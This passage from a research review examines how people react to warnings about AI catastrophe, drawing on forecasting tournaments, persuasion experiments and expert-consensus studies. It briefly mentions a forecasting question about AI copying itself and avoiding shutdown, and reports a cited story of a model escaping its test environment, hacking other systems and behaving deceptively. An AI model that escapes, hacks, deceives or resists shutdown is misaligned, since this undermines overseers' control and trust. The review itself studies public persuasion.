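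Unlike the engineer's meeting, a deliberative poll gives participants balanced materials. In an ordinary discussion, a view held by one person in ten may get about a tenth of the speaking time, but balanced materials can give it half. A deliberative poll on AI catastrophe would therefore measure what people believe after hearing both sides properly, but would tell us little about what a lone dissenter can achieve without a moderator. The organisers also have to decide what counts as balance, which is hard when experts disagree so widely. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares also asked people the same questions before and after a two-sided conversation, but its audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI extinction.

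### Two attempts to settle the argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people who disagreed about AI risk together for months of discussion, and neither attempt changed many minds. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various disasters and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For AI catastrophes in general, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

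When the institute published the results in July 2023, some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never seen the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted he had been unprepared to explain to intelligent sceptics why AI was underhyped.

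By then, the institute had run a second project, which dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out exactly why they disagreed. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century could be so important. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

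Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
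| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Almost all of the change in percentage points came from the concerned group. Relative to their starting points, though, the two medians moved equally, with the sceptics' rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a fifth. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the sceptics' mean fell.

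Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but it's doubtful how much the sceptics influenced them. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six cited policy responses as their reason. Only one mentioned something that sounds like a sceptic's argument, a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. The project had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussion, so we can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

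### Why they moved so little

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also agreed that very capable AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

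The strict definition of catastrophe explains only a small part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

The two sides started from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. When asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

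Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best ones had to resolve by 2030. A person's current estimate should equal the average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what a fairly good crux looks like with these numbers for a concerned participant:

25% = (20% × 6.2%) + (80% × 29.7%)

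There is a 20% chance that the event happens, in which case this person's estimate falls to 6.2%. Otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The equivalent for a sceptic who starts at 1% is

1% = (20% × 3.37%) + (80% × 0.41%)

Even if a good question had the more alarming answer, this sceptic's estimate would be only about 3%, well below most of the concerned participants' starting estimates.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who were not persuaded by theory said a real demonstration would make them more worried, while the concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

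The groups also tended to have different cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A warner can therefore spend a long time on a question that would change their own mind without persuading a listener who thinks little depends on it. Asking sceptics what would change their minds looks like a better use of the first meeting.

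One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Conformity could explain this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that surprising new information had appeared. This is another reason for a lone dissenter to start with one respected colleague.

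These results may make persuasion look harder than it usually is. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics had already thought about the question in the 2022 tournament. Each side had 11 members, so no one dissented alone. The group could also reach a decision without anyone giving way. Colleagues who have never given AI risk much thought might change their views more.

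However, small or ambiguous changes in belief are common when experts argue with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among researchers who had collaborated with their opponents, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had and 41% said it was complicated.

The sceptics later had some reason to reconsider. The institute scored the tournament's short-term predictions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result that AI achieved, and superforecasters 9.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 25% and 7.2%.

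This is evidence against the superforecasters' timelines, and anyone who expected humans to remain in charge until 2450 should probably choose an earlier date. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the sceptics in the collaboration already expected very capable AI this century and still thought it would probably not wipe people out.

Some of those who gave low risk estimates didn't find them reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. A dissenter who wants precautions might win more support from such people by discussing the precautions than by trying to raise their estimates.

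## What have experiments with warnings about AI catastrophe found?

A short warning about AI catastrophe usually leaves people somewhat more worried, at least for the next few minutes. Newcomers to the subject seem to respond most, and experts hardly at all. The experiments found little sign that frightening people about AI backfires. But none of them presented the person giving the warning as outnumbered, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to lone dissenters.

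Unlike most people, the sceptical forecasters who barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument had mostly thought about AI risk before. Researchers have used headlines, articles, videos and a public talk to try to persuade people who hadn't.

### Headlines and articles

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three preregistered studies with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's catastrophic risks, the harms it already causes, or its benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across the three sets.

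The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale also used in the third study, ratings rose by 0.31 points, about half as much relative to the range. That increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

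This finding is hard to interpret because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone could become more convinced that AI is able to escape human control without thinking it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effect they describe as consistent is on capability.

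A headline also gives people little reason to change their minds. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested an even shorter message, a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read the warning, 58% among those who read no such sentence, and 59% among those who read a hopeful one. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

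Longer texts have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave some respondents to an American survey a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI. These readers rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than a control group did. An article of similar length about AI's benefits raised the ratings by only half as much. But the negative article dealt with errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, not extinction. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a filter they couldn't apply to the control group, which had nothing to read. The two groups may therefore also have differed in patience.

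*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used real articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. One article compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading excerpts, 97 Americans saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less faith in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about safety testing were about 37 times more probable. These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The result for loss of human control, the question most closely related to catastrophe, was inconclusive.

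The evidence that the articles reduced faith in safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered one set of questions about testing before reading the articles and a different set afterwards, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions tended to draw more pessimistic answers, faith in testing would have appeared to fall even if the articles had no effect.

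Hou and colleagues included the frightening articles only to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions. They found hardly any effect among the other 718 participants. Someone preparing a warning can probably worry less about such wording than about the warning's content.

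An older and rougher set of studies found a similar shift. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

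There was no control group, and participants answered the same question before and after an alarming video, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. The observatory also reported how many people became more aware of the risk, but it scored both lower and unchanged estimates as "no effect". A backfire could therefore have shown up in the average but not in that count.

### The Harvard talk

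The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied was closer to how people warn about AI in practice. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because learning from human writing may help them understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

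About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the anonymous polls both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. (They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so smaller changes did not show up.)

The less people said they had known about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimates:

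| How much they had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing before and also raised their estimate.

Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little changed their answers, all upwards. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all nine would have gone up only once in 512 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But we can't tell how much of it came from the arguments and how much from the mood in the room or a wish to agree with the speaker. A control group at an unrelated talk would have helped, and so would an author with less at stake than Soares. The two experts who lowered their estimates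 are too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

Forty people answered only the first poll. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second poll, the results exaggerate his effect. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might have felt they had known little beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

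People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.8 points, among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. It could equally be overconfidence, because an hour spent mainly on one side's case can make a disputed question seem more settled than it is.

Nearly everyone in the audience already wanted the risk to be a global priority, so Soares was hardly a dissenter there. The event shows that a speaker can move a sympathetic audience further, which is much easier than persuading a team that finds the idea absurd.

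### Readers who already know the field

Field included a small experiment in his survey of AI experts, randomly giving each of them one of four texts. In one, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explains why AI might not share human goals. Another was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention extinction.

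Experts became slightly more concerned about catastrophe after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's dramatic account had about the same effect as the WIRED article. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past this stage, about 22 per text, which was too few to detect anything but a large difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a good text would have a modest effect on experts.

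Some readers had clearly looked for flaws. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph, and gave the example of transistors, which cannot shrink forever.

The experts at Harvard, Field's readers and the forecasters all changed their views only slightly. They may have been stubborn, or they may have already considered the arguments and so had no reason to change their estimates on hearing them again. But AI experts don't always know the arguments, as Field's figures on instrumental convergence show.

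### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. In their second study, people who saw catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints at such an effect but just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). But they also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely, a difference that was further from significance.

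Neither result held up in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. Ratings of impact rose by 0.11 points and ratings of likelihood by 0.07, both compatible with no effect. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

So an employee who warns about extinction probably won't make colleagues care less about biased models. But the critics also worry about which problems get money, news coverage and political attention. Unlike concern, these resources are limited, and asking people how worried they are can't show where the resources go.

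### Which warnings do people find compelling?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which were most likely to spur people to act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Respondents completed 15 rounds, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

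Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk in their abstract as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only how messages compare with one another. A respondent who found all four alarming still had to call one the least compelling, so the theme that came last may have persuaded people too. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which a user described AI as a good therapist that eventually made them doubt what was real.

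Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger they have never experienced. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking of messages can't test them.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand policies that reduce AI risk, including the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak. But they were arguing for a campaign about jobs and children. The test also didn't require participants to sign or join anything.

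Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a possible way to make warnings about catastrophe more compelling. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The firm held two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, its script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

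In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others, including Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

This fits what the sceptical forecasters said, that a real demonstration would worry them more than theory. But Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by adding an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, so the story may not explain all of the improvement.

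Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious proposed, including an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The two rounds of dial tests don't show whether the messenger matters, because the second round replaced the people giving the warning with a different kind of evidence. A proper test would give everyone the same warning and change only its source. Researchers did this in an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, and found that it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. But energy use is a much less contentious subject than extinction, and neither messenger was disagreeing with colleagues.

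The other evidence doesn't separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message. Field's readers found Russell's text the most convincing of the four, perhaps because of his reputation, or perhaps because he made a better argument. Field also cites Vael Gates's interviews with about 100 AI experts, in which machine learning researchers preferred material aimed at them, which tends to be more technical and to come from other machine learning researchers. In an online discussion of the Existential Risk Observatory's results, one reader credited the success of a CNN clip to the fame of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it. Another credited it to how well James Barrat, who also appeared, spoke.

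Campaigners already act as if the messenger matters. The advocacy group ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme on YouTube, and the episode got 1.8 million views (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The view count shows that a familiar presenter can reach many people, but it doesn't measure whether they believed the warning.

Participants in these studies were never told that the warner was in the minority. Hoes and Gilardi tested sets of headlines, Soares addressed people who mostly agreed with him, and Engagious used three famous executives who all gave the same warning. A poll about pausing some AI research, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, came closest. Respondents were told that "some" technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and that "other technology leaders" took a different view. An estimated 51% of American adults supported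 a pause, compared with 58% to 61% in polls by YouGov.

Even that wording doesn't indicate which side is larger. And we can't attribute the gap to the mention of disagreement, because these were separate polls, and support was still 60% in one YouGov version that also included a short statement of opposition.

Researchers could test how people treat a lone dissenter by showing everyone the same video of an engineer who warns about AI catastrophe. They could tell some viewers that most of the engineer's colleagues agree, others that none do, and the rest nothing about the colleagues.

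### Do frightening warnings backfire?

The idea that fear puts people off has a theoretical basis in the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. According to the model, people who hear a warning first consider whether the danger is serious and likely to affect them. If not, they ignore the warning. If so, they become afraid and consider whether there is a response that would work and that they could carry out. If they see one, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

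The theory therefore predicts trouble for a speaker who tells people that AI may kill everyone and gives them nothing to do about it.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that this trouble is less common than the theory implies. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with over 27,000 people, mostly in studies about health. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. Messages that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of those that didn't, but messages without such advice still helped on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

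Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues disputed in 2013 that fear works by itself. They argued that a proper test should vary both the threat and people's ability to respond to it, then measure behaviour. In the few experiments that did this, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had a good way to respond. The two analyses differ on whether fear is useless without a remedy, but neither suggests that it usually makes things worse.

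*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) is the study people most often cite as evidence that dire warnings can backfire. Students read an article about global warming that ended with either disastrous consequences or possible solutions. Those who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the disastrous ending. Feinberg and Willer reasoned that the suffering of innocent people, including children, contradicted this belief, and that students could protect the belief by doubting the science.

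The first experiment had only 97 participants and the second had 45, and the effect depended on participants' existing beliefs about justice. These results suggest that some listeners will react badly, but not that a typical listener will.

A much larger study, on climate change, had more mixed results. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A text designed to provoke negative emotions raised the proportion of people willing to share climate information by about 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. But none of the interventions made people do more of a tedious task that would get trees planted, and several made them do less. Fear may be better at getting people to pass on a warning than at getting them to make an effort.

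Warnings can also annoy people by making them feel that someone is trying to control them. Psychologists call the resulting urge to resist "reactance". In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, every kind of disaster image made people feel that their freedom was under threat. The effect was about twice as large when they suspected that an image was AI-generated or saw it labelled that way. People who felt more reactance were less willing to make sacrifices for the climate. Suspected or labelled AI images also reduced trust in the source, but images that people took for photographs did not. This suggests that people distrusted the source because the images seemed fake, not because the subject was frightening, so people who warn about AI should probably avoid illustrating their warnings with fabricated images.

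A warning that provokes some reactance hasn't necessarily failed. In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, threatening and humorous messages both made people feel that their freedom was under threat, but both also increased their sense of the risks of smoking. Because the humorous messages also provoked reactance, a speaker is unlikely to avoid it by being less alarming.

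None of the experiments on AI found that a warning made people less worried on average, though a minority may still react badly. At Harvard, six of 89 people lowered their estimates, and none of the six had started with little or no knowledge of the subject. The results may also not apply to an engineer who warns colleagues in a meeting, because the colleagues may have to stay until the end, while people who dislike a warning can close a web page or skip a book talk.

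Nobody seems to have tested whether a warning about AI works better with a remedy attached. Engagious ended its script with specific regulations but didn't test a version without them. The evidence from health suggests that including a remedy is worthwhile. The engineer could ask colleagues to run a particular test before the launch, instead of only telling them that they might all die.

### The experiments compared

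All of these studies measured reactions immediately, so how long the changes last is unknown.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Headlines, or none | AI seemed more capable of causing catastrophe, with no consistent loss of concern about present harms | The capability question also asked about likelihood |
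| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans | Articles on catastrophic risks | Less positive about AI and safety testing | Before-and-after comparison, with different questions about testing |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch people | Articles or videos | Average estimate of extinction risk rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | No control group |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard talk | Talk, debate and questions | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | No control group, and a sympathetic audience |
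| Field | 87 AI experts | One of four texts | No clear change | About 22 people per text |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 competing messages | Existential risk was the least compelling theme | Measured preference, not belief or action |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Warnings from executives, then a real incident | The incident seemed more persuasive | No scores or sample size |

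## How do listeners react when they learn that other experts disagree?

Hearing from one expert on each side of a question makes people think experts are more divided than they are, even when they know how many experts hold each view. This can help a lone dissenter, whose position then seems to have more expert support than it does. But learning what experts think changes people's own worries much less than it changes their beliefs about expert opinion. Resigning from a well-paid job probably makes someone who warns about AI seem more sincere, though there is little evidence on how much it persuades people.

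No experiment on AI seems to have varied how many experts disagree with the person giving the warning. Field asked AI experts why they disagree, but not how their disagreement looks to others. The evidence therefore comes from research on climate change, vaccines, food and film reviews.

### False balance

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute. When nearly all the experts are on one side, critics call this false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers can correct for false balance when they know exactly how many experts are on each side.

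In Koehler's first three experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review. They then estimated the film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some participants also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative, labelled as such. They estimated scores for the good films that were 1.6 to 4.9 points lower than the estimates of people who saw only the counts, and they distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films. The effect was largest when Koehler made participants read the excerpts by asking them to rate each one.

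The excerpts had a larger effect on people's general impression of the critics. When Koehler asked how much the critics had agreed, the average rating was 2.53 among people who had read the extreme reviews, 3.63 among those who had seen only the counts, and 4.48 among those who had read two typical reviews. So the choice of which experts to quote can make a field look more divided or more united. An article that sets Yampolskiy's 99% against LeCun's near-zero resembles the pair of extreme reviews. If it quoted two researchers who put the risk at 5% and 10%, readers might not realize how widely opinions range.

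In Koehler's next study, on economics, each of 393 people saw how a panel of economists had responded to one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel economy rules, and only 2% disagreed. When participants also read a comment from each side, they perceived less agreement on these two issues and were less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two issues that divided the economists.

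Participants may have largely understood the numbers but been less impressed by them. When Koehler asked how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement, the distortion was not statistically significant (p = 0.107).

AI researchers resemble the divided economists on whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing something as bad as extinction, so quoting one researcher from each side shouldn't mislead readers much. This one-against-one format helps the most unusual views most, so it would mislead readers more about a dissenter who thinks catastrophe is practically certain, which few experts believe.

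Koehler suggests several possible causes. One is that people make too little allowance for how someone chose an example. In an earlier experiment, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalised from him to other guards, although they knew he had been picked for his unusual cruelty. Another is that seeing two experts disagree makes people feel unsure.

In experiments described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, readers gave less weight to climate change deniers when a statement emphasised expert agreement. Koehler cites research suggesting that vaguely saying someone is in the minority doesn't fully undo the distortion. In another study he cites, numbers worked better alongside a photograph of a scientist or group of scientists who held the majority view. A warner with allies could do the same. For example, a photograph of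 the 1,171 AI company employees who signed a statement in July might make more of an impression than the number alone.

### Does it help to say that experts agree?

Even a little disagreement among experts can apparently weaken public support for a policy. In a survey experiment, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied how certain scientists appeared to be. Modest dissent made people less supportive of environmental policy.

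Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse, whether support rises when people learn that scientists agree, on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis. A control group read neither message. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with the control group.

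| What the researchers measured | 97% message | 97% and 88% message |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists that humans are changing the climate | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 would move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about the 68th percentile, while an effect of 0.05 would move them only to the 52nd. People readily corrected their idea of what scientists think but worried about as much as before. The evidence that support for action didn't change is weak, but any increase must have been small.

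This is hard to reconcile with Aklin and Urpelainen's result. Perhaps the first signs of dissent do more harm than a few extra percentage points of agreement do good. Participants in Većkalov and colleagues' study already thought about 85% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change, so the message could not surprise them much. It raised perceived consensus more among people who had not heard it before and among those who trusted climate scientists less, who had more room to raise their estimates.

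The 88% figure added no measurable benefit. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that it may be too low to convince people, since it leaves room for dissent. A simpler explanation is that participants had already guessed about 84%, so they learned little from it. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because far fewer than 88% of experts agree that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If people need near-unanimity, citing the share of experts who agree is a poor way to support a warning. But if the share only has to be higher than people expected, citing it could still persuade listeners who assume that hardly any AI researchers take the risk seriously.

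These results are mildly encouraging for a lone dissenter. If hearing that nearly all scientists see a danger hardly increases people's worry, hearing that most experts don't may hardly reduce it. A manager who answers an engineer's warning with a survey of sceptical experts could change what the staff believe about experts without much changing their fears about the system. This is an inference from research on climate change, though, and nobody has shown that reassurance works the same way.

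### When the dissenter raises the alarm

In most climate studies the dissenter says the danger is small, whereas someone who warns about AI says it is large. The vaccine experiments that Koehler reviews are a closer match because their dissenters also warn of a danger. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues gave people newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Some articles gave only the expert view that there is no link, while others balanced it with claims that there is one. Readers of the balanced articles thought the experts were less certain and more divided. Those claims were wrong, so a dissenter can evidently create doubt about a consensus without a good argument.

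With genetically modified food, too, the dissenters are the ones who see a danger. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes a study in which researchers told people that scientific agreement on either the climate or genetically modified food was high or low. Changes in perceived consensus shifted beliefs on both subjects.

An alarmist may have an advantage over someone who reassures. *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (Viscusi, 1997) surveyed people about environmental risks and found that when sources disagreed, people gave far too much weight to the higher estimate, whether it came from government or industry. If two equally credible experts put an AI risk at 1% and 20%, a listener with no other information who weighted them equally would settle on 10.5%. One who gave the higher figure three-quarters of the weight would settle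 on about 15%.

*Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) found the same tendency, particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers gave less weight to the high estimate than non-smokers did. People who already live with a risk may be more willing to believe the reassuring expert. AI engineers could be similar, since they too have chosen to keep doing something that others call dangerous.

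Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, got a different result with 608 college students. The students saw a decade of local temperatures and marked their best, high and low guesses for 2011–2020 on a picture of a thermometer. They then opened and read sealed forecasts attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, and guessed again.

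Cameron compared their answers with a standard rule for combining forecasts, which gives more weight to the more certain ones. If *E* is a forecast and *V* its variance, a measure of how uncertain it is, the new best guess should be

(*E*₁/*V*₁ + *E*₂/*V*₂ + *E*₃/*V*₃) ÷ (1/*V*₁ + 1/*V*₂ + 1/*V*₃)

Say a student expects 64°F, the government scientists expect 66°F and the environmental groups expect 71°F. If all three are equally uncertain, the student should move to 67°F. If the environmental groups' variance is twice as large as the others', the student should move only to about 66.2°F.

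The students did not follow this rule, but on average they weren't "alarmist learners" either. They also showed considerable "ambiguity aversion", which in Cameron's model means that people rely more on their own opinion when outside sources disagree more.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cameron defines an alarmist learner as someone who overreacts to outside information, giving it a total weight above one. A student could favour the higher forecast without doing that, for instance by weighting it 0.6, the lower forecast 0.1 and their own guess 0.3. Still, ambiguity aversion could be a serious problem for anyone who warns about AI, because expert estimates are so far apart that listeners may ignore both ends of the range and keep their original opinion.

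It is also unclear which side doubt would favour. Someone unsure about climate change may see no reason to pay a carbon tax, and someone unsure about a vaccine may put off having it, so in both cases doubt leads to inaction. Doubt about AI might lead a government to put off regulation or a company to put off a launch. Aklin and Urpelainen's finding therefore can't settle whether disagreement among AI experts would help or hurt the case for caution.

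### Speakers who changed sides

When experts disagree, listeners who can't judge the arguments may judge the speakers instead. A speaker who has switched sides seems to have an advantage, because they have heard the other side's case and once believed it.

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tested this with videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who helped lead the campaign against genetically modified crops and later supported them. They showed each of 727 Americans one of three extracts from a talk he gave in 2013. In the first, he only described the crops' benefits. In the second, he listed his old objections, called them myths and answered them. In the third, he did the same and also explained how he had changed his mind. He had realised that he was defending the science on climate change while rejecting it on crops, so he read more of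 the research.

Viewers of either conversion video rated Lynas's arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the first video did. The longer explanation did not increase this effect. Neither conversion video clearly made Lynas seem more credible. Lyons and colleagues conclude that converts persuade through "strong arguments, not costly signals". A costly signal is a statement that is more credible because the speaker gives something up to make it.

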